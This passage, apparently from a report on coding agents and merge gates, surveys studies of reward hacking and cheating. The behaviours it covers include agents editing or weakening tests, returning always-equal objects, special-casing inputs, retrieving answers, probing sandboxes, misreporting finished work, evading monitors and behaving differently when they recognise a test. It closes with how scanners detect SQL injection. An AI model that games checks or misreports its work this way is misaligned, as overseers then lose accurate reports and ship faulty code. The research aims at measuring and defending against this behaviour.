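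This limits how much retries can help a weak model. In the example, the weaker agent's passing code is correct 83% of the time, however many attempts it makes, while the stronger agent's first attempts are correct 90% of the time before any testing.

A stronger agent lowers the share of passing code that is faulty only if the tasks stay about as difficult as before, and teams tend to give better agents harder work. If the stronger agent gets 30% of these harder tasks right and the tests still miss 20% of faulty attempts, 32% of its passing code will be faulty, nearly twice the weaker agent's share on the easier tasks.

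## How often coding agents tamper with tests or copy the answer

The arithmetic so far applies only to agents that try to solve the task. Some agents instead change the test, trick it, or look for someone else's answer. Published rates of this behaviour range from under 1% to over 90%, mostly because researchers have put agents in very different situations.

### What agents do instead of solving the task

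The most obvious way for an agent to tamper with tests is to edit them. It can delete a failing test, tell the test runner to skip it, or weaken its assertion until the code passes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 was clearly told not to modify the tests. One test required two values to be different, but the code kept making them the same. The model changed the test to require them to be the same and added a comment justifying the change.

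Other agents leave the test files alone and write code that games the comparisons in them. Most assertions check whether a result equals an expected value, and a program can return a special object that counts as equal to anything. GPT-5 did this in a Django task. A program can also keep a hidden count of how often a function has run, so that it returns different results when a test calls the function twice with the same input.

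Special-casing is the most direct form of test fitting. The program checks for the exact input that a test uses and returns the expected answer, but handles all other inputs normally.

Answer retrieval, or finding an existing solution instead of working one out, leaves the tests alone altogether.

### METR's early count

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) was an early attempt to count such cases. METR ran an early version of OpenAI's o3 model on two sets of tasks. On HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it cheated in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often, and on one problem it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea of doing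 so. The RE-Bench problems may also have been harder.

Telling o3 not to cheat barely helped when METR tested several added instructions on one task, 20 times each. The model still planned to cheat in most runs, including 14 of the 20 in which the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intention, it said no all ten times, though on some other tasks it reliably said yes. METR knew of only one comparable case among its human testers, who earned money for high scores.

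These counts include only the cheating that METR found. It read runs by hand if they had unusually high scores or another model had flagged them as suspicious. When METR tried both methods on the same set of runs, they agreed on two cases, and each missed at least one that the other caught. It was also hard to decide what to count. On one task, agents often wrote code to read answers that they wrongly assumed were available. METR counted this as reward hacking but admitted that it wasn't clearly cheating.

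### Tests that contradict the request

ImpossibleBench, released in October 2025, avoids the problem of finding and judging cases by using tasks that agents cannot pass honestly. Zhong and colleagues took tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written request. For `smaller`, an altered test might require 5 for the pair 2 and 5. A correct function fails that test, so any program that passes has violated the request. The pass rate is therefore also the cheating rate, and the ideal score is zero.

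The benchmark has two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes a single expected answer. The "conflicting" version keeps the original assertion and adds another that demands a different answer for the same input, so no ordinary function can satisfy both. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. The researchers kept 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified after discarding any altered test that either the project's real fix or the unrepaired code could pass. They also used 103 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

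Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. Their instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found an incorrect test.

The agents often cheated anyway. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, the rate was 76% for GPT-5, 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for o3. On the conflicting versions, it was 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. The agents cheated far less on the contest problems, where GPT-5's rate was 2.9% on the one-off version, possibly because a contradiction is easier to miss or explain away in a large project than in a single function.

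Newer models have replaced all eight that the researchers tested, so these rates describe the agents of 2025. The experimental findings on what raises or lowers the rates may stay relevant for longer.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often the models cheated on the contest problems. When told only to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting versions. A stricter prompt told them to look for wrong tests, stop if they found one, and not shape the code around it. This cut the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where loosening the prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

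Giving agents a formal way to stop worked better there. In the main experiment, the prompt told agents to stop if a test was wrong, but the surrounding software kept returning failed submissions for another attempt. When agents could instead end the run by submitting a set phrase that asked for human help, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 improved much less. A merge gate that can only pass or fail a submission puts an agent in much the same position as the main experiment did.

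Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored performance on those tasks. This worked well against cheating by Opus 4.1, because Claude models mostly cheated by editing tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used deceptive comparisons, hidden counts and special-casing, so they could still cheat without editing the tests.

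Allowing repeated submissions raised the average score on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. Surprisingly, agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on the impossible versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues point out that even a shortcut can require an agent to understand the project first, which takes longer on a hard task.

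### When a special case is a fair reading

A pass on ImpossibleBench proves that the code contradicts the request. It doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

Under the loosest prompt in the experiments, agents had to follow the specification and pass all the tests without changing them. No program can do both if a test contradicts the specification. Suppose a test requires `smaller` to return 5 for the pair 2 and 5. An agent might return 5 for that pair and the smaller number for every other pair. This passes the test and breaks the specification on only one pair out of billions, which is arguably as close as possible to following the prompt. A good engineer would still have pointed out the conflict. An agent doesn't have this excuse under the strict prompt, which specifies whether the test or the specification takes priority and what to do when they conflict.

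In a large project, an agent may not realise that a test conflicts with its task. In one Django example, the task was to stop using the old names of some database settings, but the altered test required the old name to take precedence when both old and new were present. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied the test and described its code as preserving backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. Tests in a mature project often record requirements that aren't written down anywhere else, so an agent has some reason to trust a test over a short bug report.

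Many good programs treat zero or an empty list as a special case because the specification requires it. A reviewer can often distinguish a rule from a stored answer by trying nearby inputs. A rule about negative numbers, right or wrong, will apply to −8 as well as −7, while a stored answer for the inputs −7 and 3 will work only for that pair.

Reading an agent's reasoning may not show whether it meant to deceive. *Why do models task game* (2026) examined models that misrepresented their work and found that their written reasoning often contained no plan to deceive. A typical line was "Let me summarize what I've done." The post concludes that it is unclear how much of this misreporting is intended to deceive and how much is a habit that happens to mislead.

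For a merge gate, the agent's intention matters less than whether it mentions the special case. If it does, a person can correct the bad test in a few minutes. But a gate that checks only the test result will merge the code either way.

### Looking for the finished fix

Looking up the answer appears to be much more common than tampering with tests, at least among some open models on benchmark tasks. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) ran three of these models on 300 bug fixes from SWE-bench Multilingual and 113 longer tasks from DeepSWE, three times each. The same three models then judged the full record of every run, including their own, and voted on whether the agent had tried to find the solution and whether it had succeeded. People also checked a sample of the runs, and their verdicts on whether the agent had tried matched the models' verdicts 87.8% of the time.

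The table covers runs with internet access and an ordinary prompt. "Passed with help" means the agent found useful information about the solution and then passed the tests.

| Agent's model | Multilingual: tried | Multilingual: passed with help | DeepSWE: tried | DeepSWE: passed with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.7% | 35.7% | 89.1% | 7.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7% | 63.9% | 55.5% | 3.2% |
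| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1% | 72.1% | 74.6% | 3.8% |

Agents often tried to retrieve answers on both benchmarks, but they seldom succeeded on DeepSWE, probably because there was less to find. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of how many passes depend on retrieval. Cutting off internet access hardly changed the number of attempts on either benchmark.

An agent that passes with help may not have needed it. The Qwen model used information it had found in 72.1% of its runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, but when Ludwig and colleagues told it to work independently, its pass rate fell only from 89.6% to 76.9%. It could evidently solve most of those tasks by itself. The instruction also reduced all three models' attempts to get help to 14% or less, a much bigger effect than METR saw with o3.

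The ordinary prompt neither allowed nor prohibited looking up the solution. Looking up a solution is often sensible in everyday work, and an agent may be unable to tell that someone is using the task to measure or train its ability.

The tasks in *Shortcutting the Fix* came from well-known benchmarks, so the models could potentially find published fixes. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether models still look for fixes when the problems are unseen and there are no fixes to find. While building a private collection of training tasks for coding agents, Gui had noticed that models kept searching the project's history for the fix that was made later. The study used 20 difficult tasks from that collection, drawn from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Nine models each attempted every task three times. They had no network access, the project history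 contained no later versions, and they could read the code but not change it.

Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer. They usually tried to solve the task honestly first and started searching when they got stuck. Gui sorts the attempts into three levels of severity. The lowest is looking through the visible project history for later versions. The next is searching the history's internal storage for deleted versions. The highest is leaving the project to search the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sandbox.

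In one run, DeepSeek's model was trying to fix a timing bug in Linux. It reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that whoever set up the task might have left the fix behind. It searched the project history, the network and the disk, found nothing, and went back to the task. GLM-5.3-Flash remembered that FFmpeg's developers had fixed the bug it was working on and tried to download their code. When that failed, it worked out the fix by analysis.

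At least one model tried this on every task except two of the simplest, which were to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice and to add one label to a table of image formats. The models differed widely. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash made at least one attempt on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi-K2.7 did something suspicious on only one of the ten, a build failure where looking at the installed packages is a normal part of the job. Claude Opus 4.8, Gui's baseline, was flagged only on that task out of all 20. The study included no GPT or Qwen models.

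Gui recorded which kinds of attempt appeared in any of the three runs, so the results don't give a rate per run. None of the attempts could have worked, so the study measures models' tendency to try, not any effect on the code. Gui thinks models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers. That fits with models searching where there was nothing to find, but the study didn't examine how the models were trained. Some of the behaviour could also come from ordinary engineering habits that models picked up from human examples.

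The two studies of answer retrieval also define cheating differently. Ludwig and colleagues count an agent as cheating if it writes out a fix it remembers from training. Gui considers that honest work, and takes the same view of an agent that happens to see later changes during a routine look through the full project history.

### What happens in ordinary work

All of these studies gave agents tasks that researchers had chosen, but the research organisation Transluce looked at real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, August 2026) covers about 8,600 sessions with coding agents. Somewhat over half came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions from open-source developers, and the rest came from Transluce's own staff.

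Zhang looked for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means describing the work to the user more favourably than the evidence supports, for instance by reporting that tests passed when nobody ran them. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's own work without permission, for instance by deleting a failing test, loosening an assertion or skipping a required review.

Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the public sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%. The study's headline figure of about 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to the public sessions, and the rate across both groups is closer to 1%.

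Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using detailed written rules. To count as severe, the behaviour had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight into production. Honest mistakes did not qualify. For every case that Opus 5 rated severe, GPT-5.6 Sol then made the best argument that nothing wrong had happened and decided whether the verdict should stand. Zhang and her colleagues used cases where the two models' verdicts differed to improve the rules.

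The rules distinguish repairing a test from gaming it by whether the edited test can still separate correct code from incorrect code. If a test fails because its sample data lacks a field that the program now requires, adding the field is a repair, but deleting the failed assertion is gaming. The rules don't excuse an agent for bypassing a check just because it disclosed the bypass, unless the user had knowingly agreed to it.

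In one case of overselling, a user asked an agent to update a project's integration tests, which check that several parts of a program work together. The agent removed one test that it couldn't get to pass. In its private reasoning, it mentioned the removal and added that "most of the core functionality remains intact". It then gave the user a report that listed the integration tests as converted, with a green tick.

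Agents often justified leaving tests out by saying that the failures were unrelated to their change or existed before it. This may well have been true in some cases, but the agents seldom checked. The transcripts rarely contained enough of the project for Zhang to check either, so most of these cases remained ambiguous.

The 1.9% figure is hard to apply elsewhere. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had unusually detailed review rules for agents to break. Many other sessions had no required check, so agents had nothing to evade. Much of the evasion involved skipping reviews or other checks, so the rate for tampering with tests alone must be lower.

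Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a much broader definition on 20,574 sessions, some of them also from SWE-chat. They collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. The 22.6% is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It includes cases too minor for Zhang to call severe, and leaves out any false report that the developer believed. Complaints of all kinds became less frequent over time, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

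False reports take time to deal with even when someone catches them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) studied cases from SWE-chat in which the agent later admitted that its report was wrong. The most common problem was overstated success. Dealing with a false report took an average of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes.

False reports are far more common in tasks designed to reveal them. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files, then compared the agents' reports with the files they had opened. The agent skipped some files in two-thirds of the runs and didn't tell the user in about four out of five of those, so roughly half of all runs ended with a misleading report.

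### Why the rates can't be averaged

| Study | Situation | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3 on a broad set of software tasks | any cheating that METR found | 0.7% of runs |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 on bug fixes with one altered test answer | any pass | 76% of tasks |
| Ludwig and colleagues | three open models on benchmark tasks | any attempt to find the solution | 55–91% of runs |
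| Zhang | public sessions of real work | severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of sessions |
| Tang and colleagues | complaints by developers | misreported work | 22.6% of complaints |
| Smyth and colleagues | reviews of many files | unread files that the report didn't mention | about half of runs |

These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict one another and their average would be meaningless. Some count attempts while others count only successes, and some are shares of runs while others are shares of complaints. Most importantly, an agent can pass ImpossibleBench tasks only by cheating, whereas it can solve most ordinary tasks honestly.

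Suppose that one task in 50 has a test that contradicts the request, and that an agent cheats on half of those tasks and never on any others. It would score 50% on ImpossibleBench and cheat in 1% of its ordinary work. The 50% figure is more useful for comparing agents or for planning work where bad tests are common, while the 1% figure is a better estimate of how much cheating a team will see. Bad tests can be common. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, including many whose tests reject valid solutions.

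In the formula for the overall miss rate, *c* is a share of faulty changes only, so neither number is *c*. As a rough illustration, take 100 changes, of which 20 are faulty. Suppose that one of the 20 passes because the agent exploited the gate, in line with a cheating rate of 1% in ordinary work, and that the tests miss 20% of the other 19. Then *c* is 5%, and about 4.8 faulty changes get through, one because of cheating and 3.8, almost four times as many, because of ordinary gaps in the tests.

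Agents would cheat more often on tasks that are too hard for them or that have contradictory tests. They would also cheat more as training progresses, because rewarding a rare exploit makes it more common.

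## Whether better training and instructions stop the cheating

Newer models have replaced many of the agents in those studies, and the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seldom cheat on at least one broad test. This is the best evidence so far that developers can train models not to cheat.

### The newest scores

Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios of ordinary work and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the tracker's launch in December. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still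 using and didn't report it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 figures are on Gray Swan's own site, and the others come from Faisal's report.

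Newer models cheated much less than older ones from the same developer. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models had cheating rates between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Skill may explain part of the improvement, since an agent that can finish a task honestly has less reason to cheat. But AISI's results suggest that training matters more.

The lowest scores are less precise than they look. With five runs of each of 25 scenarios, a single cheating run adds 0.8 percentage points to an agent's average, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score could come from one run. One cheating run in 125 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The tracker is easily precise enough to distinguish a model that cheats 1% of the time from one that cheats 60% of the time, but not from one that cheats 3% of the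 time.

### When the agent recognises a test

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but a model can still notice that it is being tested.

In November 2026, peralice gave two Claude models a task with an obvious planted shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

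peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and covers one environment that looks little like normal work. Because the runs were expensive, peralice tested only the change of wording that had seemed most telling in earlier experiments. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 paranoid, and peralice changed it after a reader's comment.

A more innocent possibility is that the line about measuring behaviour helped Fable 5.2 understand the task, because it hints that the shortcut is off limits. Either way, people who give an agent real work don't normally include such a line, so the 34% figure is more relevant to them.

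On peralice's benchmark, which is still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two tie on Gray Swan's tracker. Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that peralice at first suspected the graders had flagged it by mistake, but a closer look showed that it had misreported numbers in its own code, and the difference changed what the solution did. It also exploited a flawed task from an established benchmark after peralice had raised the target score. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

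Anthropic's own audits suggest that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour fairly often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, another recent model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it. In 43% of transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

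The effect on a test score is easy to write down. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test, *t* its cheating rate in those runs, and *u* its rate in all others. Then

measured rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

With peralice's figures of 7% and 34%, an agent that recognises nine tests in ten would cheat on 9.7% of them. It would cheat 34% of the time in real work, provided it never mistook that work for a test. If Fable 5.2 recognised all of Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, and the same fivefold difference applied, its 4.1% would correspond to about 20% in real work.

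That is a worst case, and one odd environment is a poor basis for the fivefold figure. Zhang's rate of about 2% in public sessions suggests that cheating is far less common in real work, though her study counted only severe cases and came out before Fable 5.2. Still, a low cheating rate on a test that the agent might recognise is best treated as a minimum.

### What instructions achieve

Telling an agent not to cheat takes almost no effort. It made little difference to o3 when METR tried it in 2025, but later results are better.

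*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models with three prompts on 23 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which an agent has to break into a deliberately weak program and find a secret string. The agents had web access, and solutions were online. One prompt didn't mention cheating. The standard warning told agents to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look up or hunt for the answer. The severe warning listed the prohibited actions, threatened automatic failure and said evaluators were monitoring for integrity.

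| Prompt | Runs with a cheating attempt | Passes that involved cheating | Tasks solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 33.0% | 78 of 210 | 26.1% |
| Standard warning | 18.6% | 30 of 204 | 36.0% |
| Severe warning | 8.5% | 11 of 185 | 34.4% |

An AI judge, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers checked the 1,518 runs, and the researchers excluded 23 in which one model had barely acted. Honest solutions became more common under both warnings, so the agents had been cheating on some puzzles they could solve honestly. The clearest case was Claude Opus 4.8, which tried to cheat on 65% of the puzzles without a warning and on none under the severe one.

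Cheating by searching the web for a solution fell from 161 runs to 25, while cheating by looking for the answer inside the agent's own test environment rose from 15 runs to 20. Seven models searched their test environment for the answer only after the severe warning. In seven runs under that warning, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

Each model tried each puzzle once per prompt, so the averages are more reliable than any one model's result. The severe warning said that evaluators were watching, so part of its effect may be of the kind peralice found, and a team would lose that part if its agents came to doubt the threat.

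Dreadnode named the prohibited behaviour in its warnings, but a team can't name an exploit it hasn't thought of. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested how much that matters. For each of 89 coding tasks, they left a folder with the official solution and tests where the agent could find it, as if by accident. Software recorded every access to those files, so nobody had to judge whether the agent had cheated. Five models attempted every task under five prompts, ranging from no warning to an explicit ban on reading the folder.

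| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | Hint of a leak | No solution or test files | Folder named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues regard the general warning in the second column of figures as the realistic case, since designers don't know their own blind spots. The warning cut cheating roughly in half for four of the models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more with it. The specific instructions worked far better, but a team that knows enough to write them can usually remove the leak instead.

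Even an exact rule leaves room for interpretation. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but reasoned that running the files was not the same as reading them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was warned against unintended solutions, but reasoned that using the official solution was valid problem-solving.

The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. The researchers say a note in the folder indicated that agents should stay out, but the note only describes what the files are for, so an agent that opened them broke no explicit rule. After one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the official solution and offered to redo the task without it. On the other hand, the software could record only the planted shortcuts, so it counted agents that cheated in other ways as honest.

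Cheating can depend on one ambiguous phrase in a prompt. In a small experiment reported in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that the task would evaluate its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own reasoning, and Astra used the engine in none of five games. The first prompt didn't say whether tools counted as part of the model's ability, so using the engine is weak evidence of dishonesty, but failing to disclose it is more worrying.

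A good result on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Roth and colleagues also ran the four models other than Gemini on two other cheating benchmarks. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench and on at most 2% of those in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 cheated the most of the four on the planted folder and the least on ImpossibleBench. Older low scores don't guarantee good results on other tests either. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tested 13 models on tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0%.

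### What training rewards

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why penalising detected cheating during training may not stop it. An agent receives a reward for finishing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Training favours breaking the rule whenever doing so yields more reward on average, after penalties.

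A simple version of the argument takes four numbers. Let *s* be the chance that a shortcut earns the reward, *h* the chance that honest work does, *d* the chance that the monitor catches the shortcut, and *P* the penalty as a multiple of the reward. The shortcut pays when

*s* − *h* > *d* × *P*

Suppose that a shortcut works 95% of the time, the monitor catches one in ten, and the penalty is five times the reward. The right-hand side is then 0.5, so cheating earns more reward on average than honest work on any task where honest work succeeds less than 45% of the time. Honest work earns more on easier tasks, which fits the finding by Roth and colleagues that agents cheated more on harder ones. But further training can also teach the agent which shortcuts the monitor overlooks. If that halves its chance of getting caught, the threshold rises to 70%, and the agent learns to cheat on more tasks.

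Developers can raise the penalty or improve the monitor. Baum accepts that better monitors help but regards the result as a cat-and-mouse game. Training a model separately to respect rules may not solve the problem either, because a model that can tell this training from ordinary task training can learn to follow the rules only during the rule training.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) test an alternative to penalising cheats. When their monitor detects a cheat, the training method confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which the researchers delete once training ends. The deletion can also remove cheats that the monitor never detected. The experiments covered only small models and simple monitors, so it isn't clear whether the method would work for a leading coding agent.

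In August 2026, Anthropic researchers also reported what can happen without such precautions. They deliberately trained a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments with known flaws. The model learned to cheat in those environments, and in simulated security tests it went further, attacking outside systems to steal an answer key. An earlier version, from before this training, never did that.

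The trained model behaved well in evaluations where no scorer was apparent and misbehaviour would earn it nothing, so ordinary safety tests revealed little. A merge gate is an obvious scorer, so an agent like this would behave worst when facing one. The researchers had deliberately left the flaws in place, and they think the result resembles what a normal training run might produce if a developer did little to prevent cheating.

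Some evidence suggests that ordinary training pushes in the same direction. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, a 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what a grader prefers, relative to what the user or developer intended. If so, the newest models may have low scores because developers constantly work against a pressure that grows with training, and a developer that neglected this work could lose the gains.

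### Cheating that spreads between agents

In all of these tests, the agents worked alone. On a shared project, agents read one another's code, so a cheat that has been accepted can serve as an example to the others.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions. The tasks were contest problems from ImpossibleBench, each with one faulty test, and the instructions prohibited special-casing. In the main team experiment, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

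Both figures are for one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and the contrast between them depends on the setup. In another experiment, the same model cheated 44% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat and 96% of the time when it contained one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the rate rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

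An example of an accepted cheat shows agents a method that works and suggests that it is allowed. To separate these two effects, Vaid showed agents the same code with different labels. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered, but most agents still used the method. Even without an example, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they were told in a single sentence that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

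Rejecting cheats only partly stopped agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection if they came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted.

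The effect didn't always last. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat was more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%), but the difference mostly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would arise and spread in a real project.

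A study at Meta also found large differences between models, but the ranking was different. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models to cheat and gave their passing code to other agents as reference material. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in up to 84.9% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in up to 76.5%. Claude Opus 5 never exceeded 17.4%, and GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. So knowing that a model comes from Anthropic or OpenAI is not a reliable way to predict whether it will cheat. A team that mixes models would have to test the combination it uses.

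### A 1% rate over thousands of changes

Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of its changes, every cheat leaves faulty code, and the gate misses them all. A team that handles 10,000 changes a year will accept about 100 cheats a year. There is only a 5% chance that its first 300 changes will include none.

The 100 cheats are unlikely to be spread evenly. Agents cheat more on hard tasks and where the tests are wrong, and Vaid's results suggest that one accepted cheat can lead to others nearby. Most projects might have none while a few have dozens, probably in the code that was hardest to write.

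Cheats this rare are also hard to find by spot checks. A reviewer who reads 100 changes chosen at random has a 37% chance of seeing no cheats. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a team would have to read about 300 changes and find no cheats, then repeat the check whenever it switched to a new model.

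## What code scanners catch, and why their warnings are ignored

A team with no time to read 300 changes can still scan all of them. A scanner applies the same rules to every line and can get through a large project in less than an hour. But scanners miss most real faults, and developers learn to ignore their warnings because many are false. If a team responds by letting the scanner block merges, an agent can get its change accepted by fixing the fault or by making the warning go away without fixing it.

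### How a scanner works

Suppose a web application looks up a visitor's account by name:

```
name = request.args["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

If a program pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command, the visitor can insert their own code. This is called SQL injection.

Scanners find such faults in two main ways, as Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner explain in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (2022). The simpler way is to search the text of the code for suspicious patterns, which works even if the code doesn't compile. For example, a rule might flag every database command that a program builds by joining strings.

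The other way is to convert the program into a more abstract form, such as a graph of which statement can run after which, and to follow values through it. A data-flow rule would treat `request.args` as a source of untrusted data and `db.execute` as a sensitive operation. The scanner traces the visitor's text through `name` and `query` into the database, so it raises a warning.

The pattern rule would give the same warning if the program joined two fixed strings, which is harmless. Data-flow tracking avoids that false alarm but still relies on assumptions. If the application first checks the name with a function that the scanner can't interpret, the scanner can either warn, which is a false alarm if the check works, or stay silent, which misses the fault if it doesn't.

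Security scanners tend to err on the side of warning. According to *ZeroFalse* (2025), which uses language models to filter false alarms, they often assume that a program can take every path through its code, and they flag any route from untrusted data to a sensitive operation. Most commercial tools are nonetheless allowed to miss some errors, according to AcaWiki's summary of *A few billion lines of code later*, a 2010 article by the builders of Coverity, a commercial scanner. They recalled that researchers were still arguing around 2000 over whether to allow this.

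How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the type of fault. Facebook tolerates more of them for security and privacy than for style, because a missed security hole does far more harm than a few wasted minutes.

### A thousand warnings

*RealVuln* (2026), which compares 15 scanners, cites a report by the company Ghost Security in which 91% of 2,166 findings were noise. If a scanner gives 1,000 warnings and the same share are false, 90 are real. A reviewer who has time to check 100 warnings, picked at random, will find about nine of those 90 faults. If the scanner caught only half of the faults in the code, there were 180 in total, and the reviewer has found about 5% of them.

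The reviewer may not read all 100 warnings. There is a 39% chance that the first ten are all false, which would persuade many people to stop. If only 20% of the warnings were false, the reviewer would find about 80 real faults in 100.

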